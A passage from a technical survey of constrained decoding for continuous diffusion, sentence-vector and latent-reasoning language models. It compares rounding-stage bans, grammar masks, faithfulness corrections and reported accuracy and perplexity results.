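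| ELF | The network in a special decoding mode, then the most probable token | None |
| ConvergeFlow | Nearest embedding, or the token with the largest weight | Token weights at every step |

Diffusion-LM's final softmax computes the word probabilities at each position from that position's vector alone. Li and colleagues, who built the model, expected the vectors to end exactly on word embeddings, which would have made rounding them to words trivial. They suggest that the vectors missed the embeddings because the original training objective required the model to commit to a single word only at the lowest noise levels.

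Their clamping trick replaces the network's prediction of the clean vectors, $f(x_t, t)$, with the nearest word embeddings at each step. The program then adds noise to reach the next noise level:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\;\mathrm{Clamp}(f(x_t,t)) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha$ sets the proportions of signal and noise. Clamping very early could fix the words before the network's predictions have settled, but Li and colleagues found that clamping at every step did little harm.

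The program could also apply the constraint during clamping, by searching only the allowed tokens or by using an automaton to find the nearest allowed text. The network would then receive the allowed choice at the next step and could adapt the surrounding words to it. But the noise added after clamping can still move a vector into a forbidden cell, so only a restriction at the final conversion would guarantee that the output contains no forbidden text.

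Plaid, the model in *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models* (Gulrajani and Hashimoto, 2023), uses its whole network for the final conversion, so each token's score depends on the vectors at all positions. This score, or logit, is the sum of two terms. The first comes from a formula and measures how well the token's embedding fits the noisy vector at that position. The second comes from the network and is meant to capture how well the token fits the rest of the text.

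This stronger conversion lets Plaid stop removing noise earlier and make some of the choice between tokens during rounding. When Gulrajani and Hashimoto replaced it with a simple fixed rule, the model's loss bound rose from 3.89 to 4.03. RePlaid, the updated version by Yang and colleagues, also takes the most probable token at almost zero noise.

LangFlow runs its network once more after the last update and takes the most probable token at each position. For their bound on the model's likelihood, however, Chen and colleagues assume that the program draws the final tokens at random. Joint inference can replace either method, using the search instead of taking the most probable token at each position and the sampler instead of the random draw.

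In Plaid, RePlaid and LangFlow, a program could also mask banned tokens at every step, before the model averages the embeddings into a target. For a rule that links positions, the program could weight the embeddings by each token's probability among the valid texts, which the automaton calculation already provides. The vectors would then move toward allowed tokens without the gradient computation that makes Diffinity slow.

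The rounding step has to leave a banned token out of its search even if the token has already been masked out of the average. Suppose three tokens have embeddings at −1, 0 and 1, and the middle one is banned. Equal weights on the outer two give an average of 0, which is the banned token's embedding, so an unrestricted search would select it.

ELF offers no such opportunity before the final step. Hu and colleagues train one network for two tasks, with an extra input that switches between them. In denoising mode, the network predicts vectors of 768 numbers per token. In decoding mode, which runs only once, it cleans up the vectors, and a learned matrix turns them into logits. ELF's embeddings are contextual, so a nearest-embedding search over a fixed table isn't possible either. But the final logits cover every token in the vocabulary at every position, which is enough to apply a mask or an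 automaton.

### Vectors that converge to a token

Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *ConvergeFlow*, address the problem of vectors that stop between embeddings. Their flow model has 130 million parameters and predicts each clean vector as a weighted average of the token embeddings. The weight of token $j$ at position $i$ is

$$w_j \propto f_j \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - \alpha_t e_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

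Here $f_j$ is a factor the network learns, $\sigma_t$ is the noise level, and $\alpha_t$ is a scale that rises to 1. As the noise level falls, the exponential puts more of the weight on the nearest embedding, and this pulls the vector toward that embedding.

The theorem states that each vector converges to the embedding of some token as the number of steps grows, even if the network's predictions contain errors. It requires every $f_j$ to be positive and its logarithm to change at a limited rate along the path. The steps must also shrink rapidly near the end. If time runs from 0 to 1, each step's length divided by the cube of the time remaining after it must stay below a small constant.

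The evenly spaced steps in their experiments don't meet this last condition. With $N$ time points, the last step has length $1/N$ and leaves $0.5/N$ of the time, so the ratio is $8N^2$, or 8,192 for 32 points. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the sampler they tested, and the evidence that its vectors converge comes from measurements.

Li and colleagues compared two rules for choosing the final token, by nearest embedding and by largest weight, which should agree once a vector has converged. The two rules agreed at 99.16 percent of positions with the fewest steps and 99.82 percent with the most. In a text of 1,024 tokens, that still leaves about nine disagreements with the fewest steps and two with the most. A constrained system must therefore restrict the rule that produces its output, because checking the tokens from one rule and emitting those from the other would break the guarantee.

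The vectors can converge to the embedding of a banned token. A program could exclude that token from the average by setting its $f_j$ to zero at every step. The theorem should then apply with the remaining tokens as the vocabulary, and the vectors would converge to allowed embeddings. This convergence holds only in the limit of many steps, so the program would still need to restrict the rounding step.

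Joint rounding with these weights would also exclude every forbidden text, but it might rank the allowed ones badly. Li and colleagues train only the average, and many different sets of weights can give the same average, so the weights may not be good estimates of how likely each token is.

### What is left to choose from

One objection to restricting the final conversion is that the model generates the vectors without accounting for the restriction. If the vectors encode "The cat meowed" and the rounding step bans "cat", the output might be "The dog meowed". An autoregressive model with the same ban would choose "dog" before the verb and could then write "barked".

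The objection is more serious for formats. If the model has written a paragraph of prose and the rounding step requires JSON, joint rounding will return valid JSON, but its contents may be just the best-scoring tokens that fit the format. The automatic completion by Mündler and colleagues had a similar weakness. It made nearly all the C++ programs valid, but few more of them passed their tests. Joint rounding should do better because it takes into account the model's preferences, though only those that remain at the end.

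How much remains depends on the noise level. Suppose a vector has settled exactly on the embedding of "cat", which is now banned. The squared distance from there to "car" is 1.0 and to "dog" 1.2, and the rest of the sentence favors "dog" by 1,000 to 1. The exponential in ConvergeFlow's formula, which also appears in Plaid's logits, favors "car" by a factor of

$$\exp\left(\frac{1.2 - 1.0}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

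At a noise level of 0.5, this factor is about 1.5, so "dog" wins easily. At 0.1, it is about 22,000, and "car" wins. As the vectors get closer to their tokens, ordinary rounding becomes more reliable, but a late ban becomes cruder because the second choice depends more on the geometry of the embeddings and less on the sentence.

Plaid's two-part logits may allow a partial remedy. When the program has to replace a token, it could rely mainly on the term for the surrounding text and give less weight to the distance from the finished vector. The exclusion guarantee would still hold because it applies to any finite scores.

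In both Diffusion-LM and RePlaid, words with the same part of speech tend to have embeddings close together, so the nearest substitute for a noun will often be another noun. Gulrajani and Hashimoto note that the denoising process distinguishes between distant embeddings early, and between nearby ones only at low noise levels. Restricting the final conversion to tokens should therefore do the least harm when a close substitute is acceptable, and the most when the format needs a completely different kind of token.

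Waiting until the end to apply the constraints also makes it more accurate to treat the positions as independent. Yang and colleagues prove that, for an ideal network, the total correlation between tokens given the vectors falls steadily as the noise decreases, so it is lowest at the rounding step, when the fewest alternatives remain.

Restricted rounding also distorts the relative probabilities of valid texts. For a given set of final vectors $x$, the sampler draws exactly from the model's token distribution with the forbidden texts removed and the remaining probabilities divided by $Z(x)$, the probability that an unrestricted draw would be valid. Across many runs, this division gives vectors that were almost certain to produce invalid text as much weight as vectors that fit the constraint well.

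Suppose half of all runs end with $Z = 0.9$ and the other half with $Z = 0.01$. If the forbidden texts were removed from the model's own distribution, about 99 percent of outputs would come from the first half. With restricted rounding, only 50 percent do. The program could correct this by keeping each run with probability $Z$ and otherwise starting again, which would take about 2.2 runs per output here. But if $Z$ is tiny for nearly every run, the program could need an impractically large number of attempts.

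### Combining guidance with exact rounding

A better answer to the objection is to apply the constraint twice. Guidance moves the vectors toward valid text while the content can still change, and joint rounding removes any violations that remain. The guarantee depends only on joint rounding, so guidance can be approximate without weakening it.

One of Plaid's demonstrations shows why guidance and an automaton would complement each other. Gulrajani and Hashimoto guided the model to include "Donald" somewhere in the text and "Trump" nowhere. In a sample they selected, the model wrote about "Donald V. Davis", a former senior aide to a senator. Guidance had led it to a different person instead of leaving a gap where the surname would have been. But guidance made "Trump" less likely without ruling it out, whereas an automaton at the rounding step could have excluded the name in every tokenization.

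Diffinity, the automaton-based guidance method by Kim and colleagues, already has nearly everything required for this combination, but it doesn't use its automaton in the final conversion. Adding joint rounding would require one more pass through the same automaton, without computing a gradient.

The change would also help when a required word isn't the most probable token at any position. Joint rounding would put the word where it lowers the probability of the whole text least.

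Diffinity's results show how often the restricted conversion would have to change an output. At the most effective guidance scale, it would change 31.6 percent of the JSON outputs and about 7 percent of the sentence-pattern outputs. After guidance by the best trained classifier, it would have to change every JSON output and nearly 98 percent of the sentences. In each case, all the outputs would then be valid, provided that a valid 64-token text exists and the program does not round its probability to zero.

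These figures don't measure how much the text would change. Fixing a missing quotation mark might take one new token, while fixing an output that had switched to prose might take dozens. No one appears to have published a test of joint rounding on a continuous language model, with or without guidance, so its effect on text quality is unknown.

Late restriction should do less harm to models that generate text in blocks. The program can round each block jointly and pass the automaton's state to the next, as long as the text can still finish in the remaining positions. The model then generates the next block based on the corrected tokens. Sigma uses blocks of 32 tokens, so a correction near the start of a long answer could influence almost all of it.

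The closest precedent, *Control-DAG* (2024), uses a different type of parallel model, the *directed acyclic transformer*, which predicts a graph of possible texts in a single pass. Each node has a distribution over tokens and weighted links to later nodes, where the weights are probabilities, and every path through the graph spells out a text. Control-DAG converts the graph into a weighted automaton and intersects it with automata for the constraints, such as names that must appear, a list of permitted words or a target length. It then searches for the best remaining path. This improved the model's output in dialogue and in describing structured data.

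Control-DAG shows that a parallel model can produce useful text when the constraint applies only at the final choice of tokens. However, the links in its graph carry information about which tokens belong together, which the separate distributions from a continuous model lack. Joint rounding would therefore have to rely on the vectors already representing a consistent text.

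## Does a ban at the decoder reach a model that computes in vectors?

Restricted rounding turns each vector into one token. This would still work for *Projected Autoregression* (2026), whose model refines a few vectors at the end of the text before committing them to tokens. Other recent models use one vector for several tokens, a whole sentence or a step of reasoning. A mask can still control the tokens these models emit, but by then the model has already determined much of the content. Views about enforcement differ first on whether that matters.

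### Where each design chooses its tokens

Three designs provide the token probabilities that a mask needs at different points.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, present CALM, which predicts one vector for each chunk of $K$ tokens. A transformer reads the text so far, and a small network, the *generative head*, combines the transformer's output with random noise to produce the next vector. A separately trained decoder computes logits for all $K$ positions from that vector and takes the most probable token at each. A softmax can't cover infinitely many possible vectors, so there is no formula for the probability of a chunk. With four tokens per vector, a CALM model of 371 million parameters scored 5.72 on a measure of how well sampled text matches real text, compared with 6.05 for an ordinary transformer of 281 million. The CALM model needed 34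 percent less computation per generated token.

Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024), in *Large Concept Models*, represent each sentence as one vector using SONAR, an existing encoder and decoder for 200 languages. Their model, developed at Meta, generates the next sentence's vector from those of the earlier sentences, and its best versions do this by diffusion. The SONAR decoder then turns the new vector into text token by token.

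Many language models write out their reasoning as text before they answer. Coconut, introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), replaces some or all of this text with *continuous thoughts*. Between two special markers, the model feeds its last hidden state straight back in as the next input instead of computing logits from it. As *The Weight of Silence* (2026) puts it, "no word was ever selected". After the second marker, the model writes ordinary tokens.

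| Design | Content of one vector | Where a mask can act | What the next vector depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | $K$ tokens, usually four | On the decoder's logits for each chunk | The emitted tokens |
| Large Concept Model | A sentence | On the decoder's logits for each token | The earlier sentence vectors |
| Coconut | A step of reasoning | On the tokens written after the reasoning | The question and the earlier thoughts |

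### What a mask still guarantees

The exclusion guarantee holds for single tokens and strings in all three designs because it depends on the decoder's mask, not on the vector.

A mask guarantees a ban only in the decoder that applies it. Barrault and colleagues stress that the same sentence vectors can be decoded into another language without running their model again, and SONAR can also turn vectors into English speech. A mask on the English word "cat" would not stop a French decoder from producing "chat" or the speech decoder from producing a spoken "cat". *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment*, which extends the approach to images and video, uses the decoder of a newer SONAR version that supports 1,500 written languages. A publisher who wants to ban a word in all of them needs a separate list for each language.

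### When the sentence is settled before the mask applies

Suppose a Large Concept Model generates the vector for "The cat slept", and the decoder is banned from writing "cat". SONAR's training includes translation, so its vectors mainly capture meaning, and the decoder might write "The feline slept" instead. That works for a publisher who objects only to the word, but one who wants to avoid the subject still gets a sentence about a cat.

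Some words have no close substitute. If the ban covers a surname, the decoder has to leave it out, describe the person, or write a different name, which could make the sentence false. If the sentence doesn't fit a required format at all, the decoder may produce only garbled text.

The error can also affect later sentences. If the decoder writes "The dog slept", the next vector still depends on the original vector for the cat, so the next sentence might be "It purred".

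A program could fix this by encoding the sentence the decoder wrote and giving the model that vector instead. Barrault and colleagues decoded and re-encoded predicted vectors to measure how much they shifted. For one of the two diffusion versions, the average distance between the prediction and the true next sentence on web text was 0.265 before this round trip and 0.261 after. Re-encoding therefore seems unlikely to do much harm in ordinary use, although they didn't test it with a mask.

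It might be better to move the sentence vector away from the banned word before decoding. *SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible way to do this. It trains a sentence-level model by comparing the decoder's token probabilities with the real next sentence, and the gradient passes back through the unchanged decoder to the sentence vector. The same gradient could lower the probability of a banned word during generation, though the paper doesn't test this. On one summarization test, the model scored 19.3 for overlap with reference summaries, compared with about 12 for earlier Large Concept Models and 18.9 for a token-level model. On another, it scored 16.0 and the token-level model scored 18.7.

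Moving the vector is risky because a point between two good sentence vectors may not represent a good sentence. The simplest model by Barrault and colleagues learned to minimize the squared distance to the next sentence's vector. They suggest that it therefore predicts the average of several plausible sentences, which may not correspond to any of them. After fine-tuning on stories, its output scored 0.48 for coherence, compared with 0.94 and 0.97 for the diffusion versions. Pushing the vector strongly away from a banned word could also leave it between good sentences.

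A grammar mask also doesn't control when the model stops, even if it allows the end token only in an accepting state. A Large Concept Model stops when its latest vector is close enough to the vector for "End of text." or to the previous sentence's vector. If this happens while a JSON object is still open, the program has to either make the decoder finish the object without a new vector or withhold the text.

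### Strings that cross a chunk boundary

CALM's decoder processes each vector independently of the neighboring chunks. Suppose $K$ is 2 and one chunk contains "the " and "ca", while the next contains "t" and "s". The text reads "the cats", but neither chunk contains the banned string "cat", so checking each chunk separately would miss it.

The solution is to keep the automaton's state from one chunk to the next, so that the program bans "t" at the start of the second chunk. This works because the state depends only on the characters emitted so far, not on how the model produced them. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* likewise uses only the emitted text to define which tokens a grammar allows next.

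A parser for a context-free grammar can therefore keep its stack across chunks too. This matters for JSON, where the same quotation mark can open a string or close one. CALM's decoder takes only the vector as input, so the same vector gives the mark the same logits in both cases, but the parser tracks whether a string is already open. This also works for sentence vectors, as long as the parser reads any spaces the program inserts between sentences.

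Within a chunk, joint inference over a finite automaton can choose all the tokens together, as it would for a block of a continuous diffusion model. This makes the output valid, but CALM's decoder is poorly suited to identifying the best alternative. It is trained only to restore the original tokens, which it does with more than 99.9 percent accuracy. If a vector encodes "the cat sat down", the second-best token in place of "cat" may not make sense in the sentence. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their vector space puts little emphasis on meaning.

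The generative head is a better source of alternatives. If a chunk breaks the rule, the program can draw new noise, produce another vector from the same transformer output and decode that one. If it repeats this until it gets an allowed chunk, the result is a sample from the model's own distribution over the next chunk, with the forbidden chunks removed. If one draw in five gives a forbidden chunk, the program needs 1.25 draws on average.

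Shao and colleagues use a similar method to make CALM's output less random, though they don't propose it for constraints. To sample at a temperature of 1/2, their exact algorithm draws two chunks and keeps the result only if they are identical. A faster version draws a large batch at once, and it took about 100 draws per chunk to match an ordinary transformer at a temperature of 0.6. The generative head has about 10 percent of the model's parameters, and the draws can run in parallel, so trying a few dozen alternatives to a banned string seems practical.

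Repeated sampling may not be enough for an unfamiliar format. If only 1 percent of draws fit the grammar, 20 draws will all fail about 82 percent of the time. The program could then fall back on joint inference over the decoder's logits, which still guarantees the exclusion but may produce a strange chunk.

Whichever method produces the chunk, CALM reads the emitted tokens before it predicts the next vector. Shao and colleagues chose this design for quality. In a smaller test, the model scored 4.70 when it read the decoded tokens and 3.25 when it read the vectors directly. This design also lets a correction influence everything after the current chunk, as with Sigma's blocks.

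### Reasoning without tokens

In Coconut, a mask on the answer works exactly as in an ordinary autoregressive model, because the model writes the answer one token at a time. A mask during the continuous thoughts would have no effect on the model's computation, because each step passes its hidden state directly to the next. Hao and colleagues note that a program can still compute a softmax from each hidden state to inspect it. Masking a token in that softmax would change only the inspected probabilities.

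Coconut's first thought in a mathematics problem often decodes to tokens that match possible intermediate results. If a rule bans the number 180 from the output, Coconut could therefore still use 180 in its calculation and give an answer without it. A rule might also force a bad answer. Suppose the reasoning leads to "blue", but the format allows only "yes" or "no". After masking, the decoder returns whichever of the two has the higher logit, although neither answers the question.

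How much the model gains from continuous thoughts depends on the task. With GPT-2 as the base model, Hao and colleagues report these accuracies in percent:

| Method | School mathematics | Logic problems that require search |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| No reasoning steps | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Continuous thoughts | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1 | 96.6 |

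A pause token carries no information about the problem but gives the network more computation. Pause tokens did almost as well as continuous thoughts on the logic problems, so most of the reasoning there may take place in the network's layers. No output mask controls those layers in any transformer, whether or not it uses continuous thoughts.

Later work keeps the same division between thoughts and answers. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) defines Coconut's output as the tokens decoded after all the thinking steps. *MIRAGE* (2026), on agents for mobile devices, describes a version whose final output can be an action. A mask could ensure that this action has the right format, but not that the agent chose it for an acceptable reason.

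One variant, Soft Thinking, allows a mask during reasoning. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) uses it as a baseline. Each step is an average of token embeddings weighted by the tokens' probabilities, so a program could give a banned token a weight of zero before taking the average. As in continuous diffusion models, though, the average could still be close to the banned token's embedding, and related words could express the same idea.

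### Should the rule apply to the reasoning too?

There is a good case for enforcing rules about words or format only on the output. Software that parses JSON receives characters, so nothing in the model's vectors can break the format. A word ban may not even make sense for the vectors, since a Large Concept Model has no information about which language the decoder will write in. Hao and colleagues go further and say that models should ideally have "the freedom to reason without any language constraints". They want better and more efficient reasoning and don't discuss formal constraints, but a mask on the answer is compatible with that freedom.

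The case for extending the rule to the reasoning is stronger when the ban is meant to control more than the words themselves. If a company bans a client's name to protect a secret, "our largest customer in Oslo" may reveal as much as the name. If a lender must not consider an applicant's age, removing the word "age" from the explanation doesn't change the decision. Masking written reasoning wouldn't solve this either, because the mask controls only the words, and Hao and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model may write one line of reasoning and use another. Written reasoning does still give an inspector something to read.

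Applying the ban during training is a partial solution. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains a token-level model with the grammar mask in place, rewarding each complete output and updating the model's weights accordingly. The model can thus learn to choose tokens that lead to good valid texts, instead of relying on the mask to correct it at the end. The method is meant to improve constrained output, not to control the model's thoughts, but in Coconut the same kind of training could also change the thoughts, because gradients from the answer pass through them.

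Rewarding compliance during training would be harder with CALM. Shao and colleagues point out that such training usually raises the log-probability of rewarded samples, which CALM can't compute directly. In either model, training would only make compliance more likely, so the decoder would still need the mask.

Another possibility is to make the hidden choices discrete. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts discrete units above the token level. Barrault and colleagues tested a version that builds each sentence vector from 64 successive choices among 8,192 units. A program could mask any of these units and guarantee that the model never selects it. But the units come from clustering vectors, and each one after the first only corrects the error left by the earlier ones. No single unit stands for "cat" or for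 a client's identity, so masking one doesn't stop the model from expressing either idea.

A rule about ideas would need to define which vectors express them. In practice, this would probably require a trained classifier, which would make the same kinds of errors as classifiers that steer continuous diffusion models. None of these methods guarantees that a banned idea is absent from the model's reasoning.

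There also seems to be no published test of a word ban or a grammar on CALM, a Large Concept Model or Coconut. The guarantees for their output follow from how the decoders work, but no one has measured how often a mask would lead to a harmless paraphrase, a false statement or garbled text.

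## Does exact enforcement spoil the text?

A decoder that excludes every forbidden text may still produce worse text than the unconstrained model. Kim and colleagues, who developed the guidance method Diffinity, argue that constrained decoding distorts a model's output and that guidance preserves it better. If so, guidance is the better choice for users who can tolerate an occasional violation. But Dang and Ermon, who developed joint sampling over automata, found that exact enforcement made outputs more accurate.

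A method is faithful if it keeps the model's relative odds between valid texts. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee that the text is fluent or correct, because even a perfectly faithful method can't produce better text than the model's own valid texts.

### How a mask changes the odds

Let $c(w_{1:i})$ be the probability that the model, writing freely after the tokens $w_1$ to $w_i$, would finish with a valid text. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, show that a faithful decoder must choose each token with probability

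$$Q(w_i \mid w_{<i}) \propto P(w_i \mid w_{<i})\,c(w_{1:i})$$

A mask replaces $c$ with 1 for every token that leaves some valid ending, however unlikely, and with 0 for all others.

Their example is a grammar that accepts the string 00000 and all 16 five-digit binary strings that start with 1. Suppose the model always writes five digits and chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability each time. If the first digit is 0, only one of the 16 possible endings is valid, whereas all 16 are valid if it is 1.

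| First digit | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Probability with a mask | Faithful probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 16/17 |

With a mask, half of all outputs are therefore 00000, instead of one in 17.

The distortion can make a model fail to follow its instructions. Park and colleagues asked the language model Mixtral for a binary string that ends in 1. Without a constraint, it wrote one about 90 percent of the time. When a mask enforced their grammar, the rate fell to 30 percent, because the only string the grammar allowed that began with 0 was 00000.

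The size of the distortion depends on the grammar. Özgü and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the faithful distribution and SynCode's masked output for 14 small programming grammars. The divergence ranged from 0.006, which is almost no distortion, to 0.522.

### Correcting the distortion

Computing $c$ exactly would require summing over all possible continuations. ASAp, the method by Park and colleagues, estimates it from earlier outputs. After ASAp has generated 00000 once, it has a record of how much probability the mask removed at each position. In the example, this record gives the correct value of 1/16, so the next output has the right odds.

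ASAp takes much longer on most grammars. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and on some problems ASAp hardly got closer to the faithful distribution. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp can exclude an error only after encountering it, and that the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

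ASAp's effect on correctness was also mixed. On one programming problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct samples, compared with 12 for an ordinary mask. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it produced 69 and the mask produced 363. The mask's distortion helped there because it happened to favor the most likely output.

Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, correct a single output by revising it repeatedly:

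1. The program generates a valid text $w$ with an ordinary mask.
2. It keeps a randomly chosen beginning of $w$ and generates a new ending with the mask, which gives another valid text $w'$.
3. It replaces $w$ with $w'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{P(w')\,q(w \mid w')}{P(w)\,q(w' \mid w)}\right)$$

where $q(w' \mid w)$ is the probability of proposing $w'$ when the current text is $w$.

4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

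The total probability of all valid texts, which is too hard to compute, cancels out of this fraction. In the binary example, suppose the program rewrites the whole string at each revision. It always accepts a change from 00000 to another string, but accepts a change back to 00000 only one time in 16. The probability of 00000 then falls from 0.50 to 0.27 after one revision and to 0.07 after five, close to the faithful value of about 0.06.

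With ten revisions, the best version had about one-fifth the measured KL divergence of an ordinary mask. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also generated test files for the database program SQLite to measure how much of its code they exercised. A testing tool that started from 100 revised files reached 33.7 percent of the program's branches, compared with 28.3 percent when it started from files made with ordinary masking. However, the least faithful of their three versions reached the most branches, so greater faithfulness doesn't always make outputs more useful. They tested only one language model.

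*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) samples text from the model without constraints and rejects invalid texts, which is faithful but can be very slow. In the SQLite test, only 2 of 500 unconstrained outputs were valid. The method saves time by avoiding beginnings already found to be invalid, so in the binary example it never tries 01 twice. The samples stay exact, but the number of attempts has no fixed limit.

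Other methods make different compromises. *AdapTrack* (2025) rewrites earlier tokens, depending on how much probability the constraint has ruled out. *TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) describes sequential Monte Carlo, which develops many candidate texts in parallel and uses more memory.

Kim and colleagues object that such corrections help mainly when someone draws hundreds of samples for the same task. This objection applies to ASAp, whose first output is no better than an ordinary mask's. Repeated revision is less affected because it improves a single output, though it takes extra generation time.

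A correction trained in advance avoids most of that computation. Özgü and colleagues had a model write 1,000 texts for each grammar and trained a small predictor to estimate $c$ from the parser's state and the next token. Their simplest full version came closer to the faithful distribution than SynCode on 12 of the 14 grammars. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for SynCode and 16.6 for ASAp. It improved on SynCode for three of four SQL queries and did worse on the fourth.

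The predictor only adjusts the odds among tokens that the mask allows, so a bad estimate can't let in a forbidden text. A system can therefore exclude forbidden texts exactly without the distortion that an ordinary mask causes, but removing the distortion takes extra computation or training.

### Text quality under guidance

Kim and colleagues used their 110 sentence patterns to measure how constraints changed the quality of free text. They measured perplexity with Llama 3.1 8B, a separate language model, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate fluency from 1 to 100. They scored a constrained output only if it met its pattern.

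| Model and method | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Plaid, no constraint | 61.6 | 46.0 |
| Plaid with Diffinity | 60.0 | 35.8 |
| LLaDA, no constraint | 23.9 | not reported |
| LLaDA with DINGO | 222.8 | 3.4 to 4.0, depending on the pattern type |

Exact enforcement with DINGO made LLaDA's text nearly incoherent. Guidance left Plaid's perplexity almost unchanged, but Plaid's fluency fell by more than a fifth, which Kim and colleagues call a relatively small loss.

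Perplexity can miss such losses when the text is repetitive. Ten of Diffinity's outputs failed the patterns that required a word of a certain length. Their perplexity was only 19.6, but they mostly repeated phrases and had the lowest possible fluency score, 1.

A second experiment tested faithfulness. Each pattern allowed a sentence to start either with "It" or with a phrase beginning with "The". Kim and colleagues made the phrase longer and less likely, generated 200 samples per pattern, and calculated the ratio of sentences starting with the phrase to sentences starting with "It". They used Llama 3.1 8B to get the reference ratios.

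| Phrase | Reference | Plaid with Diffinity | GPT-2 Small with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 10.1 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| "The first" | 0.11 | 0.03 | 1.7 |
| "The first rule of Fight Club is" | 0.0000013 | 0 | 1.3 |

Diffinity's ratio fell as the phrase became less likely, but GPT-2's didn't. GPT-2 chose between "The" and "It" before the mask forced the rest of the phrase, so the phrase's length had little influence on the choice, which is the same mistake as in the binary example.

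The reference ratios are weaker evidence of how closely Diffinity follows Plaid, because they come from a different model, Llama. GPT-2 probably doesn't share Llama's preferences either. The first pattern restricts both kinds of sentence about equally, so a mask should roughly preserve GPT-2's own odds, yet GPT-2's ratio with the mask was 1.2, far from Llama's 10.1. The experiment shows that guidance responds to the probability of the whole phrase, but not that it samples faithfully.

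It also doesn't show that exact enforcement must fail. Joint sampling includes the probability of a valid ending in each first token's weight, so it would account for the unlikely phrase before choosing "The". The GPT-2 results are evidence only against uncorrected left-to-right masks.

### Accuracy under exact enforcement

Dang and Ermon tested prompted tasks with a right answer. The function calls in the table come from the "live" part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use. Each cell shows the percentage of correct outputs, first without and then with exact enforcement. "Greedy" means the model takes the most probable tokens, and "sampled" means it draws them at random.

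| Task | Dream, greedy | Dream, sampled | LLaDA, greedy | LLaDA, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls in JSON | 63.9 / 71.5 | 22.3 / 69.0 | 59.6 / 65.6 | 56.6 / 63.3 |
| Function calls in Python | 22.4 / 69.7 | 2.8 / 67.8 | 50.3 / 64.0 | 46.8 / 63.0 |
| SQL queries | 52.7 / 53.0 | 15.5 / 52.1 | 53.2 / 53.6 | 49.8 / 53.3 |
| 4-by-4 Sudoku | 36.4 / 92.4 | 4.7 / 91.9 | 19.8 / 79.6 | 18.7 / 77.9 |
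| Reaching a target number | 53.6 / 100 | 35.2 / 100 | 53.8 / 100 | 53.5 / 100 |
| School mathematics | 39.9 / 40.2 | 15.0 / 38.0 | 49.6 / 49.2 | 46.9 / 49.2 |

Enforcement lowered accuracy in only one of the 24 comparisons, by 0.4 percentage points.

The Python results suggest that Dream often chose the right function but wrote the call incorrectly. Without enforcement, its greedy accuracy was 63.9 percent in JSON and 22.4 percent in Python. With enforcement, accuracy was almost equal in the two formats.

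Some of the other gains are less impressive. In the number task, the automaton accepts only correct calculations that end in the target, so the constraint guarantees a score of 100 percent. In Sudoku, the constraint keeps the model from changing the given digits. Only 38.0 percent of Dream's unconstrained greedy answers kept those digits, but nearly all of the answers that did were correct.

Making text satisfy a constraint doesn't always make its content correct. With unconstrained greedy decoding, about 28 percent of Dream's SQL queries broke the constraint, but enforcing it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, so most of the repaired queries must still have been wrong.

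Accuracy also improves when the constraint affects generation early. For Python calls, enforcing the constraint without changing how Dream chose which positions to fill first raised greedy accuracy from 22.4 to 61.5 percent. Accuracy rose to 69.7 percent when Dream instead chose positions by the probabilities that remained after excluding invalid texts.

### Why the results differ

Both sets of results can be correct because they come from different models, tasks and measures. Kim and colleagues applied guidance to Plaid and exact enforcement to other models. They forced chosen words into free text and measured how natural it sounded. Dang and Ermon gave the model a prompt that made the required format likely. Even without enforcement, 89.5 percent of LLaDA's greedy JSON calls had the right form, so the constraint had little to change.

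How tokens are chosen may also affect the quality of the text. DINGO always searches for the most probable valid string, while Diffinity's outputs vary with its random noise. For function calls, Dang and Ermon found little difference between greedy choice and sampling once they enforced the constraint. But free text has many good continuations, and a search that combines the most probable token at each position can easily mix parts of several continuations.

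A rough calculation suggests that the constraints themselves did little of the damage to LLaDA's text. If valid texts have a total probability of $Z$, the KL divergence of the faithful distribution from the model's own is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\Vert\, P) = \sum_{w \in A} Q(w)\log\frac{P(w)/Z}{P(w)} = -\log Z$$

If the variety of the texts stays about the same, faithful enforcement multiplies perplexity by about $Z^{-1/n}$ for a text of $n$ tokens. Even if only one text in 10,000 were valid, the perplexity of 64-token texts would rise by about 15 percent, from 23.9 to 27.6. It would rise to 222.8 only if as few as one text in $10^{62}$ were valid.

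The sentence patterns are much less restrictive than that. Some require only one word with a given number of letters, which ordinary text often contains. LLaDA's perplexity with DINGO was still 217.7 on those patterns. When LLaDA's most probable text already meets the pattern, DINGO returns that text unchanged. The high perplexity is therefore more likely to come from the greedy search or other settings than from excluding invalid texts, although the patterns may also have restricted the characters allowed in the rest of the sentence.

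### Format constraints and reasoning

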